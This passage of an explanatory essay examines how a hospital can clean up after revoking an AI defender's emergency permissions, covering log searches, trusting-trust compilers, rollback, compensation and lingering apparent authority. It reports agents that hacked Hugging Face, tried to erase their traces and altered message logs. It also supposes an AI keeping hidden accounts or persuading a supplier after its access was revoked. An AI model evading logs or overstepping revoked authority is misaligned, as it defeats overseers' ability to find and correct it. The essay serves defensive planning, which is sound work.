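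A search that finds nothing makes a leftover less likely, and the amount depends on how good the search is. Suppose the hospital thinks there is a 20% chance that the AI left an account that nobody has listed. It searches its records in a way that would find such an account nine times out of ten, and it finds nothing. The chance that an account remains is now

$$\frac{0.2\times0.1}{0.2\times0.1+0.8}\approx0.024$$

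or about 2.4%. Repeating the search hardly helps, because it would probably miss the same account for the same reason. A different method, such as checking every recent login against a list of staff and tools, might find nine in ten of the accounts that the first search would miss. If it also finds nothing, the chance falls to about 0.25%. These numbers are invented, and in practice nobody knows exactly how often a search would fail. But further searches can only bring the chance closer to zero.

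The search also depends on how complete the logs are. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) reconstructs the attack from about 17,600 actions, which the company describes as those "that we were able to recover" (quoted in Schneier, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). According to Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the company later corrected its wording to distinguish about four and a half days of recorded activity from about two and a half days inside its own systems. He explains that the duration affects which logs investigators need to examine. If they start a day too late, even a thorough search can miss an account created the day before.

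In September, Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an outside investigation based on public information, reported many previously unreported behaviours, including attempts by the agents to remove traces of their work. The companies may have known about some of these without publishing them, so the report doesn't prove that responders missed anything. OpenAI also found that its models had sometimes tried to erase or alter their message logs. The attempts it observed to change the record of the models' tool use didn't affect the logs that its monitors see. A hospital can get similar protection by sending the AI's log to a separate machine where the AI can't change it.

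Cleaning up after an authorised AI should be easier than this. The hospital knows when the grant began and which permissions it included, and an honest AI has no reason to hide its accounts. But it is harder in one respect, because the hospital may want to keep some of what its AI created, whereas Hugging Face's staff could treat anything the agents had left as unwanted. A scanner account with too many permissions looks like an ordinary scanner account, and if the hospital deletes it, the scanner stops working. The hospital should therefore make a member of staff responsible for each account it keeps, change the account's password, and remove any permissions it no longer needs.

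### Thompson's compiler

Rebuilding works only if the images and the tools that produce them are clean. Ken Thompson's 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, describes what could happen if they aren't.

A compiler turns human-readable source code into a program that a machine can run. Thompson described changing a compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it made the program accept an extra password that he knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would notice the change, so he added a second change that made the compiler insert both whenever it compiled a compiler. He could then delete both from the source code. The source code of the login program and the compiler was then clean, but every compiler built with the altered one still contained the changes.

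An administrator could read every line of the login program and rebuild it, but the extra password would return every time. Rebuilding the compiler from its clean source would not remove it either. Thompson concluded that we can't fully trust code we did not write entirely ourselves, and that checking the source code is not enough. If the AI had altered the hospital's tool for building machine images at hour three, every machine rebuilt at hour seven could contain the same hidden account.

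Thompson's example rules out complete certainty, but some rebuilds are still more trustworthy than others. His method requires access to the compiler, so if complete logs show that the AI never reached the build tools, those tools are as trustworthy as they were before the attack. Similarly, the AI can't have put anything into an image that the hospital made before the attack and stored where the AI couldn't reach it. Hugging Face did this kind of check when it verified that its container images and published packages were clean.

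The compiler itself can also be tested. In 2005, David A. Wheeler proposed compiling its source code with a second, unrelated compiler, then using the resulting compiler to compile the same source code again. The final result should exactly match the suspect compiler if that compiler has no hidden changes, was built by compiling that source code with itself, and always produces the same output from the same input. If they match, a hidden change like Thompson's could have survived only if the second compiler contained it too.

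The logs and the test also depend on software that somebody could have altered, so some doubt always remains. The hospital can reduce that doubt by keeping the AI that held the permissions out of the clean-up. If that AI wrote the scripts for rebuilding the machines, the hospital would have to trust it much as Thompson's administrator had to trust her compiler.

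## Changes to systems and to the outside world

Isolating a machine changes things that already existed, though it creates no account and reveals no password. Suppose the hospital's isolation tool edits the rules of a firewall, which controls the traffic between machines, and deletes suspicious files from any machine it cuts off. During the attack, the AI disconnects the laboratory's results server. It adds a firewall rule so that a scanning tool can still reach the server, and the isolation tool deletes a program that the intruder left there. Doctors wait four hours for blood results. Withdrawing the isolation permission at hour six, as the administrator does, reverses none of these effects.

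The hospital can roll a system back to an earlier recorded state, or it can compensate, which means taking a new action to offset an effect that nobody can erase. For some effects, neither is possible.

### When exact restoration is possible

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring a system exactly. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever is responsible for undoing the change must already be able to write that state back without anyone else's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

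The second condition depends on who undoes the change. The AI could delete its own firewall rule at hour five, but at hour seven an administrator has to do it because the AI has lost the permission. Revoking a permission can therefore make the AI's changes harder to undo, particularly if no one else knows what it changed.

Waghmare and Sufi sort the actions of AI agents into five classes and suggest how much freedom an agent should have with each.

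| Class | Meaning | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act |
| R1, restorable | All three conditions hold | Act, then notify someone |
| R2, compensable | A known further action leads to an acceptable state at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within a budget approved beforehand |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery takes a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
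| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or compensate for it | Never act alone |

If an action has several effects, the worst one determines its class. All changes to access or availability go in R3, so the isolation and the firewall rule both belong there, even though an administrator could reverse either in a minute.

They also labelled 536 tools that agents can call. They put 333 in R0, mostly because those tools only read. They labelled 115 of the other 203 (56.7%) irreversible.

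Waghmare and Sufi prepared these draft labels with AI assistance. The labels classify tools and don't measure how often agents use them. Only Sufi reviewed them, and he mostly approved ratings that an AI had proposed. Of his 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft, 67 were higher and six were lower. The sample included all 31 tools with a draft label of R1, but he gave that rating to only two tools. Much of the disagreement was about whether an outsider might have observed a change and who could carry out the recovery. The 56.7% is therefore a rough guess. The review suggests that exact restoration is rarer than the draft labels indicate, because a stricter reading of the three conditions rules out most of the candidates.

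### Restoring the old state can destroy later work

Even when all three conditions hold, restoring the old state may be a mistake. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with a text file in which an agent edited one paragraph and a later writer edited another. Restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit also erased the later writer's work, in all four versions of the file they tried. A more cautious rule restored the file only if nobody had changed it after the agent, so it preserved the later work but left the agent's edit in place. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version, worked best because it removed only the agent's edit. When both edits were on the same line, the merge made no change, and a person would have had to decide.

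The same thing happened in a database. The agent created a table, and somebody later added a row to it. Deleting the table to undo the agent's action also deleted the row. The database then matched its original state, so a check that only compared the two states would have reported a perfect recovery.

The hospital could make this mistake with its firewall. If an engineer adds a rule at hour five for a newly delivered infusion pump, restoring the configuration from hour two removes the engineer's rule along with the AI's. Deleting only the AI's rule would be better.

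A rollback can also restore the AI's access. Suppose the hospital changes the pharmacy password at hour seven, then restores the pharmacy server the next day from a copy made at hour two. The old password works again, and the AI may still remember it. After any restoration, the hospital needs to repeat the revocations and password changes it has made since the copy was made.

### Repair by selective re-execution

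Restoring a backup is often the only way to recover from a break-in. In 2011, an intruder broke into kernel.org, the site that distributes the Linux kernel. Kim (2014) recounts in *Automatic intrusion recovery with system-wide history* that the administrators noticed after 17 days and spent about a month recovering. They reinstalled every suspect server and restored the last backup from before the attack, losing all the data added after that backup.

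*Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2010) describes Retro, a system designed to undo an intruder's changes to a Linux machine while keeping legitimate ones. During normal operation, Retro logs which programs read and change which files. After a break-in, an administrator points Retro to the intruder's first action. Retro restores the files that action changed, leaves the action out, and reruns any later legitimate action whose inputs are now different. It repeats this for everything those actions affected.

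In one test, an intruder altered some database records and a legitimate user then ran a script that updated other records. Retro restored the old database and ran the user's script again, so the user's updates survived. Of the ten scenarios Kim and colleagues tried, six required nothing from the user, two required the user to confirm that a login session belonged to the attacker, and two required the user to redo some work by hand. Retro made programs take 35 to 127% longer and produced between 4 and 150 GB of logs a day, depending on the workload.

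Legitimate work can depend on an intrusion. In another test, the intruder created an account called "eve", and an administrator later created one for Alice. Linux gives each new account a number, and Alice's depended on whether eve's account existed. If Retro had rerun the command that created Alice's account without eve's in place, Alice would have got a different number, and Retro would have had to rerun everything she had done. Kim and colleagues added a special rule that lets her keep the original number.

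Retro depends on its own logs and the core of the operating system being trustworthy. Kim adds that the approach works where the logs capture every dependency and repeating an action gives the same result. A language model often doesn't meet the second requirement. If the hospital removed one of the AI's early actions and ran the AI again, the AI might respond to the attack quite differently. The hospital could use this method for ordinary programs that depended on the AI's changes, but a person would have to review the AI's own decisions.

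Retro was also limited to one machine. *Recovering from intrusions in distributed systems with DARE*, by Kim, Chandra and Zeldovich, describes an early prototype for recovering from intrusions that spread between machines.

Retro also could not undo what people had seen. In one scenario, a student changed a professor's grade file and an accomplice copied it. Retro restored the file and reran the copy command, which now failed, so the copy disappeared. If the accomplice had read the grades before then, she would still know them.

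### Messages that have already left

Suppose a program saves its state at noon, sends a message at 12:05 and crashes at 12:10. When it restarts from the noon save, it has no record of the message, but the recipient still has it. Computer scientists call this the output commit problem, and *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites work on it from 1985 and 2002. The usual solution is to hold each outgoing message until it is certain that the program will never have to return to a point before it was ready to send that message. This delays the message, and a defending AI may not have time to wait if it needs to warn a supplier that the intruder is using the supplier's login.

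Once a message has gone, the sender can only compensate. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, developed a method for long database tasks, which would otherwise hold up shorter ones. They divide the task into steps $T_1, \dots, T_n$ and give each step a compensating action $C_i$. The database then guarantees one of two sequences:

$$T_1,\dots,T_n \quad\text{or}\quad T_1,\dots,T_j,\,C_j,\dots,C_1$$

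Either every step succeeds, or the task stops after step *j* and the database compensates for the completed steps in reverse order. Other tasks can run between the steps, so they may see and use a result that a later step compensates for. Compensation therefore offsets the completed steps but doesn't make it as if they had never run.

Lecture notes from the University of Washington give two examples of compensation outside databases. After the 2010 Flash Crash, when US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, compensation meant cancelling orders, which came fairly close to undoing them. After a data breach at the University of Maryland, it meant free credit monitoring, which made misuse of the personal data easier to notice but didn't retrieve the data.

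Compensation is also a separate action, which can fail and needs its own permissions, as *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out. So if the AI loses its isolation permission while the laboratory server is still disconnected, it can't reconnect the server. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) would make permission to compensate part of the permission for the original action. The hospital's AI could then reconnect a machine after hour six, but it might reconnect one that was still infected. It seems safer for the AI to give the staff a list of unfinished repairs before hour six and let them carry those out.

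In their survey, Ding and colleagues found no work that measured how well an agent's effects on the outside world could be rolled back once its authority had lapsed.

### Restoring an agent from a checkpoint

Many agent programs save checkpoints so an agent can go back to an earlier point after a crash. Restoring a checkpoint is riskier than starting a fresh instance, because the agent resumes a half-finished task without knowing what it did after the checkpoint.

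Zheng and colleagues describe an agent that pays Bob $500. The agent makes up a reference number for the payment, and the bank rejects any second request with the same number. After paying, the agent crashes and restarts from a checkpoint saved before the payment. It sends the payment again but makes up a different reference number, so the bank treats the request as new and Bob gets $1,000 in total. A conventional program would normally save the number or produce the same one again, but a language model writes each request from scratch.

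In an experiment with a real coding agent and a simulated bank, restoring a checkpoint led to a duplicate payment in all ten runs. Ten runs without a restore produced no duplicates, which shows that the restores caused them. The experiment used only one model, and the checkpoint was deliberately placed just before the payment, so the results don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

An AI working in a hospital could duplicate a credential. If it restarts from a point just before it issued a nurse's login, it may issue a second login under another serial number. Its notes would list only the second, and the first would remain valid after hour six unless staff found it in the account system's records and revoked it.

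A restore can also revive an approval that the agent has already used. Suppose a manager approves one action with a signed token that should work only once. The agent uses the token, and then somebody restores the agent to a point before that. If the receiving service checks only the signature, it will accept the token again, possibly for an action that the manager never saw. In the tests by Zheng and colleagues, reusing a token worked both times they tried it. When the service kept its own list of used tokens, it refused every reuse.

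The service therefore has to keep that list where a restore can't change it. Zheng and colleagues cite a bug report for HashiCorp Vault, a program that stores secrets, in which a single-use token reappeared when somebody restored the database from a snapshot. The hospital should likewise keep the expiry time of the AI's grant in its own access system, so that restoring the AI to hour five doesn't give it another hour of elevated access.

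The same problem can occur even when nothing has been restored to an earlier time. Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, had several processes resume at once from a single paused approval. In 36 of 40 test configurations, every process carried out the approved action. The fix was to make each process claim the approval in a shared record before acting, so that only one could proceed.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, describe a further danger when a restore covers only some parts of a system. For example, an agent removes malware from a set of files, scans them and records that they are clean. If a restore brings back the old files but keeps the record, the agent may release the infected files as verified. Across 1,735 runs with five checkpoint systems, the researchers found that 67.2% of restores left out some internal state that mattered to the task. Only 2.3% left an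 outside effect that the agent no longer knew about, but few of the test tasks involved outside services.

They also examined whether an agent should record an action before or after carrying it out. An agent that acts first may repeat the action if it crashes before recording it, while an agent that records first may never act if it crashes in between. The hospital could send a supplier two warnings or none. In 96 workflows with a deliberate failure between the two steps, acting first led to 90 errors and recording first led to 93. Neither order solves the problem unless the receiving service helps, for example by recognising a repeated request.

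### Delaying effects and planning the repair

Several designs try to deal with irreversible effects before they happen. *Cordon* (2026) holds back an agent's irreversible actions until it can check the whole task. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) similarly lets a task take effect only as a whole, and only if the result meets the required conditions. Otherwise, the system rolls back or compensates for the intermediate steps. *POLAR* (2026) works out in advance which actions would reverse a proposed one and scores the proposed action's reversibility.

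These designs suit some of the hospital's work better than the rest. The AI could prepare a routine letter to a supplier and hold it until a person has read it. But it can't wait until the end of the task to isolate an infected machine, because the intruder would have moved on by then. The hospital can only plan beforehand how to undo the isolation, for example by recording the machine's connections and naming someone to restore them.

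Zheng and colleagues propose recording every irreversible action outside the agent. After a restore, a second language model would compare each new request with that record. If the request was really the same as an earlier one, the agent would get the old response instead of acting again. If it was different, someone would have to approve it as a new course of action. They have not yet built or tested this, and they acknowledge that the second model could make mistakes or be fooled.

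Some guarantees depend on support from the outside tool. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) lists eight ways outside effects can go wrong, such as duplicates or effects that survive after the agent abandons a task. It also identifies four points where an agent can't guarantee a correct result in general if it can only call the tool and gets no special support from it. The hospital should therefore find out before an attack whether its suppliers' systems can recognise repeated requests and cancel earlier ones.

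*When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public papers and documents about agents and found clear traces of the agent's actions in 37, but a clear account of recovery in only two. The sample deliberately favoured detailed sources. A hospital may therefore get a good record of what its AI did from a product whose documentation barely mentions how to reverse those actions. Developers may still have working recovery methods that they don't describe publicly.

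### Are all internal changes reversible?

Fokou (2026), in *PARALLAX*, makes the much stronger claim that "no action within the system's domain of control is truly irreversible". His design saves a snapshot of a file, setting or database before an agent overwrites or deletes it. He makes an exception for outside effects, such as emails and requests to other companies' services, and recommends that a person approve those.

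The claim is reasonable if it means only that the system can restore the saved data. A snapshot of the intruder's program, for example, would have let the hospital restore the file after the isolation tool deleted it. But a snapshot meets only the first of Waghmare and Sufi's conditions. Even in their file and database tests, which took place entirely inside one system, restoring the earlier state destroyed later work. Other programs and people may also have acted on the changed data in the meantime. If the AI changed a dose in a patient's record for an hour, the hospital could restore the number, but a nurse might already have given the changed dose.

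Snapshots also record only what an action changes, not what an agent learns. Reading a password leaves the file as it was, so Fokou's design has nothing to restore, even if the hospital owns every machine involved. In his main test, the system blocked 98.9% of 280 attacks, but this measures how well it prevents harmful actions, not how well restoration works after one gets through.

### Irreversible harm and irreversible gain

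The four changes from the attack illustrate that whether the hospital can undo a change is separate from whether the change makes the AI more capable.

| Change | Can the hospital reverse it? | Remaining harm | Gain for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnected laboratory server | Yes, by reconnecting it | Work that built up during the outage | Normally none |
| New firewall rule | Yes, by deleting it | None, if nobody misused the route | A route to the server until somebody deletes the rule |
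| Deleted intruder program | Only from a copy | Lost evidence | Normally none |
| Four-hour delay in care | No | Possibly serious injury to a patient | None |

The delay in care is the worst of the four and the least relevant to what the AI can do later. If a patient's condition worsened because a doctor did not see a blood result in time, the hospital can treat the patient, apologise and pay compensation, but it can't undo the four-hour delay. The delay doesn't help the AI to log in, hide or influence anyone, so it counts as zero lasting gain. The hospital would therefore be wrong to use lasting gain as its only measure of whether a grant was safe.

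The firewall rule is the opposite case. It may harm nobody, and it takes a minute to delete. But if the administrator overlooks it, the AI or anyone who takes over the scanning tool will still have a route to the laboratory server next year. That gain lasts only until someone deletes the rule. A gain is irreversible if it remains after the hospital has done everything it can to remove it, such as the AI's knowledge of patients' diagnoses when a copy exists that the hospital can't delete.

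Isolation can also increase the AI's capability by reducing someone else's. If the disconnected machine had been the one that collects security alerts, the staff would have been less likely to notice what the AI did until they reconnected the machine. Deleted evidence can have a similar effect. Investigators can learn about the intruder from the intruder's program, so losing it mostly harms the hospital. But if the isolation tool had deleted a log of the accounts the AI created, the staff would be less likely to find them all.

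A small calculation gives an idea of the difference. Suppose again that there is a 20% chance that the AI left an unlisted account. With complete logs, an unsuccessful search lowered this to about 2.4%. If the deleted log means that the search would find such an account only half the time, the chance after an unsuccessful search is

$$\frac{0.2\times0.5}{0.2\times0.5+0.8}\approx0.11$$

or about 11%. The account would exist in either case, but the AI would be more likely to keep it.

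Classifying actions by reversibility is therefore a poor way to predict what an AI will keep. In Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, an action that only reads belongs in R0, the class an agent may use freely, because it changes nothing outside the agent. But the hospital's AI made its largest lasting gain by reading the pharmacy password. Waghmare and Sufi address part of this problem by tracking the session. Once an agent has read data, their software treats any later action that could send data out as irreversible, unless the destination is approved. This restricts where the agent can send the password, but not how the agent itself can use it.

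The hospital should therefore look for gains and harms separately in the AI's log. Among the gains, forgotten firewall rules and disconnected monitoring machines come first, because somebody could use them at any moment and the repair is quick. The harms are more urgent wherever a patient is still waiting, and that list should start with the laboratory server. For files, the easiest precaution is to set up the isolation tool before an attack so that it moves suspicious files to a locked store instead of deleting them, and copies its own log there too. The staff then still have the evidence at hour seven.

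## Relationships, trust and dependence

Suppose the hospital has changed the passwords, deleted the extra accounts and reconnected the laboratory server. At hour eight, the AI asks the scanner supplier to open a remote connection for the night. It uses the supplier's own support portal, where an engineer gave it a login during the attack. The hospital no longer allows the AI to write to suppliers, but the engineer doesn't know that, so he opens the connection.

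An AI can still have authority through the people it worked with after its permissions are revoked, because revoking them doesn't change what those people believe. Some may think it still speaks for the organization that deployed it. Others may know that it doesn't, but trust it because it helped or persuaded them. Others may need it because nobody else understands the systems it changed.

### Lingering apparent authority

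Lawyers have long dealt with the engineer's problem in cases about human representatives. In US law, an agent is a person or organisation that acts for another, the principal, under the principal's control. An agent has actual authority to do whatever it reasonably believes the principal wants it to do. It has apparent authority when something the principal said or did leads a third party to reasonably believe that the agent may act for the principal. Kleinberger (2011), in *Agency, Partnerships, and LLCs*, calls "apparent authority" a misnomer, because it describes a power to commit the principal and not a right to do so.

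An agent's actual authority and apparent authority can end at different times. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) is a summary of US case law that courts often follow. Under section 3.10, a principal's revocation of actual authority takes effect when the agent has notice of it. Under section 3.11, the end of actual authority does not by itself end apparent authority, which lasts until the third party can no longer reasonably believe that the agent has actual authority.

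In one of Kleinberger's examples, an art collector writes to an auction house that a broker will bid for him. He then tells the broker not to bid but forgets to tell the auction house. The broker has lost his actual authority, but he can still commit the collector to buying a painting. *Necessity Of Notice Of Termination Of Agent's Authority* describes a real case in which a buyer named Mannia paid an agent for some land without having been notified that the agent's authority had ended. The court held that the payment was valid and that the owner, Mrs. Meeker, had to transfer the land to Mannia.

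Agency law is about human and corporate agents, and is only a comparison here. The law firm FKKS, in *Agentic AI Part II*, expects that courts probably won't treat an AI as a legal person and will ask whether the company that deployed it authorised what it did. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* applies apparent authority to customer service chatbots, where the question is what the business led customers to believe the chatbot could do. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, think agency law is useful for identifying problems with AI agents but a poor fit when applied directly.

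As a list of problems, it is helpful to the hospital, because the supplier's belief could come from several places.

| Source of the belief | Kleinberger's example | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| The principal's own message | The collector's letter to the auction house | The head of security tells the supplier to expect requests from the AI |
| The agent's accurate description of its powers while it had them | A horse buyer says she may pay up to $2,500, and her company later lowers the limit without telling the seller | At hour two, the AI tells the supplier that it may request remote connections |
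| The agent's position | A clerk at a dry cleaner's promises next-day service against the owner's orders | The AI writes from the security department's address |
| The principal's silence | An owner repeatedly pays for roof repairs that a caretaker ordered | The hospital pays for work that the AI ordered after hour six |

The hospital should therefore notify everyone who dealt with the AI, including people the hospital itself never wrote to. It can find them in the AI's log. A named member of staff should tell each of them when the AI's role ended, whom to contact instead and which of the AI's earlier requests still stand. Otherwise, the supplier may keep doing something the AI properly asked for at hour five, such as opening a connection every night.

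Stating the end time in the first message is even better. An engineer who knows that the AI's role ends at hour six has no good reason to accept a request from it at hour eight.

Telling people that the AI's permissions have been revoked may not be enough, because the supplier's portal may still list the AI as an approved contact, and an AI agent at the supplier may have saved a note that the hospital's AI can request changes. The supplier has to correct both. Desai and Riedl prefer to solve such problems in software, partly through APIs, the interfaces that programs use to send each other requests. For example, the supplier's API could check the hospital's current list of authorised contacts before each change.

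The legal rules also decide who bears a loss, but they don't determine whether the engineer opens the connection. Kleinberger describes a salesman with fake brochures who takes a $100 deposit while pretending to represent an insurance company. The company owes the customer nothing because it did nothing to make the salesman look genuine, but the customer has still handed over the money. A persuasive enough AI could get a supplier's help in the same way, without any introduction from the hospital.

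### How persuasive is an AI?

Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and two other universities tested this in four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations. They first released the study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), in June 2026. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The researchers assigned the persuaders at random and didn't tell participants which kind they had. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

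The AI systems changed opinions more than any of the human groups. They beat ordinary online workers by 8.2 points, professional canvassers by 5.9 and elite debaters by 4.6. The debaters included four world champions, had chosen the topics, and were paid to prepare for about eight hours. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

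The AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come from how much and how fast it can write. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Conversations with more checkable claims also changed opinions more, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

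This should worry a hospital whose AI sends staff a long, confident argument for each action it recommends during an attack. The hospital could limit the AI to a few claims per recommendation and require it to link each claim to the log entry that supports it. Nobody has shown that a limit that works in political conversations also works in security, but staff would at least have time to check the claims.

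Most of the effect faded. In September 2026, the researchers resurveyed participants from the first three experiments, typically ten months after their conversations, and 2,782 answered. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Participants in the donation experiment got another £1 to divide after about four and a half months, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave.

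These results don't settle how long an AI's influence over hospital staff would last. The study measured opinions about a topic, not willingness to follow the same persuader's next request. The persuaders were strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or strengthen the effect. The hospital's staff know which AI they are dealing with, have just seen it help save their network, and will work with it again tomorrow. Even a short-lived opinion can have lasting effects if the person acts on it. If the AI persuades an engineer to create an account, the account remains after he changes his mind.

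### Trust that the AI has earned

In the earlier table of lasting gains, the AI's chance of getting a machine isolated was 0.60 with or without the grant. Suppose its success during the attack has made the staff trust it more, raising that chance to 0.80. The lasting gain is then 0.20, although the AI has no more access than before.

It seems odd to treat earned trust as something to clean up. A technician who handles an emergency well gets more say in the next one, and a hospital that ignored her record would lose good advice. The extra machines that staff now isolate on the AI's advice may all be infected ones they would previously have left connected. Lasting gain measures only what the AI can bring about, so it can't be used to tell whether staff trust the AI for good reason or approve whatever it suggests.

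The hospital should want to keep trust that rests on evidence, but trust often extends further than the evidence for it. The AI's success in tracing an intruder is little reason to follow its advice about the pharmacy system. Staff may also trust the name on the account rather than the particular model. If the provider replaces the model next month, the new one may benefit from the old one's reputation, and so may an intruder who takes over the account. Resetting the AI doesn't help, because the staff still remember why they trusted it.

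A written record would preserve the useful part. For each recommendation, the hospital can note its type, which version of the model made it, and whether it turned out to be right. A new model starts with an empty record. For the most dangerous actions, a second person should check the evidence however good the model's record is.

### When the staff need the AI

There is some evidence from medicine about people who work with an AI and then have to manage without it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Some clinics use an AI that marks possible growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence that doctors' unaided performance declines after they start using AI.

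In that study, published in 2025, Budzyń and colleagues looked at 19 experienced doctors in four Polish centres. They compared the colonoscopies these doctors did without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of about a fifth.

The procedures were not randomly assigned, so the AI may not have caused the fall. The review mentions seasonal variation, trends over time and differences between the patients as other possible explanations, and treats the result as an early signal.

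A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the AI, while they used it and after they lost access to it. The researchers measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm.

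| Doctors | Before the AI | With the AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after removal differed significantly from its rate before. The AI hadn't helped the experienced doctors, so they may not have relied on it much. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase, which makes a modest change hard to detect.

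The two studies may also be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using the AI for other patients when their unaided results fell, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear after doctors stop using the AI.

A six-hour grant of permissions is unlikely to erode anyone's skills, although staff at a hospital that leaves every attack to its AI may be out of practice after a few years. A short grant can still create dependence if the staff never learn what the AI did. Suppose it added forty firewall rules during the attack, and only the AI can explain what each one is for. The staff don't dare delete them, and resetting the AI would destroy the only explanation. When a scanner loses its connection a week later, the quickest fix is to give the AI its permissions back.

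The hospital can prevent much of this by having the AI record the reason for each change when it makes the change. An engineer should check those notes before hour six, while there is still time to ask about them. An engineer who took no part in the defence can test the notes by trying to repair a copy of the network using only them, with the AI switched off. Each changed system also needs a named person who can answer questions from staff and suppliers, so that they don't have to ask the AI.

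Staff also need regular practice without the AI. They could handle some routine alerts themselves and occasionally trace an old intrusion from its log. The Polish result is a reason to test them while the AI is in normal use, since a decline might not show up once the AI has been gone for a while. Staff will be slower than the AI, so the hospital should compare their times with their own earlier ones. For work that people can't do quickly enough even with practice, the hospital can keep a second model from a different provider ready, along with the notes it would need to take over.

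## Which grants leave the most behind

The hospital gave its AI five permissions, but another owner might let a defending AI deploy code, search for vulnerabilities or start more copies of itself. The table compares twelve possible grants by what each would leave behind if the owner took no special precautions.

| Grant | Does it yield derived access? | Does its information stay useful? | Do effects leave the hospital's systems? | Is there a complete record? | Can someone else verify removal? |
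|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read logs | Only if a log contains a secret | Until the network changes | No | Usually | Only for known copies |
| Read secrets | Yes | Until rotation | No | If the secret store logs every read | Yes, by testing that the old secret fails |
| Isolate machines | No | Hardly | Yes, if it delays care | Yes | Yes, by testing the connection |
| Change access rules | Yes | Hardly | Rarely | If the AI can't edit the change log | Yes, by comparing the rules with a saved copy |
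| Create accounts | Yes | Hardly | If suppliers accept the accounts | Often scattered | For accounts in the central directory |
| Issue credentials | Yes | Until they expire | If outside services accept them | If the issuer logs each one | If services check with the issuer |
| Deploy code | Yes, possibly hidden | Hardly | If the code contacts other systems | Of the code, but not of everything it did | By rebuilding from a trusted source |
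| Search for vulnerabilities | Yes, through any unrepaired flaw | Until everyone repairs the flaw | Yes, if other organisations have the same flaw | Of the tests, but not of the AI's conclusions | Only for flaws it reported |
| Write to outsiders | Possibly, through the recipients | As long as they trust the AI | Yes | Of the messages, but not of what recipients did | Only with the recipients' help |
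| Run more copies | If the copies have their own credentials | As long as a copy or its notes exist | If copies run elsewhere | On the hospital's computers | On the hospital's computers |
| Alter or train models | Not usually | In every later instance | If anyone else gets the model | Of the training data, but not of what the model learned | Yes, if the hospital goes back to the old weights |
| Relax refusals | Not by itself | Yes, to whoever has the output | If the user takes the output elsewhere | If the hospital logs every session | Only that the refusals are back |

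These entries are judgments about a typical hospital and assume the AI runs on the hospital's own machines. If it runs on a provider's machines, the provider receives everything it reads, so reading logs and secrets also has effects outside the hospital.

The table also rates each grant alone, so it leaves out what grants allow in combination. In July 2026 guidance on agents' permissions, Microsoft warns that an agent connected to someone's messages, documents, support tickets and source code can seem harmless in each system. With access to all four, it can combine data and do things that nobody approved as a whole. Similarly, an AI that can read secrets and write to suppliers can send them the secrets, which neither permission allows by itself.

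### Vulnerabilities, copies and training

The knowledge gained from a vulnerability search can be useful far beyond the hospital. According to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a signals intelligence and cyber security agency, the models that attacked Hugging Face got onto the internet partly through a "zero-day", a previously unknown flaw. The flaw was in third-party software that OpenAI hosted, so any other organisation running the same version probably had it too. If the AI finds such a flaw in the hospital's scanner software, the hospital has to wait for the supplier to repair it, and every other customer has to install the repair.

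Staff can check that the flaws the AI reported are gone, but no test can show that it reported all of them. A second AI could search the same software for anything the first one left out, but it would then know about the flaws too.

The hospital can easily count extra copies of the AI while they run on its computers, but stopping them doesn't necessarily stop the work they started. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a program that starts a task when it no longer receives a regular signal from an agent. Shutting down the agent would start the task, so staff have to disable the task first. They can only do that if they have a record of everything the agent started.

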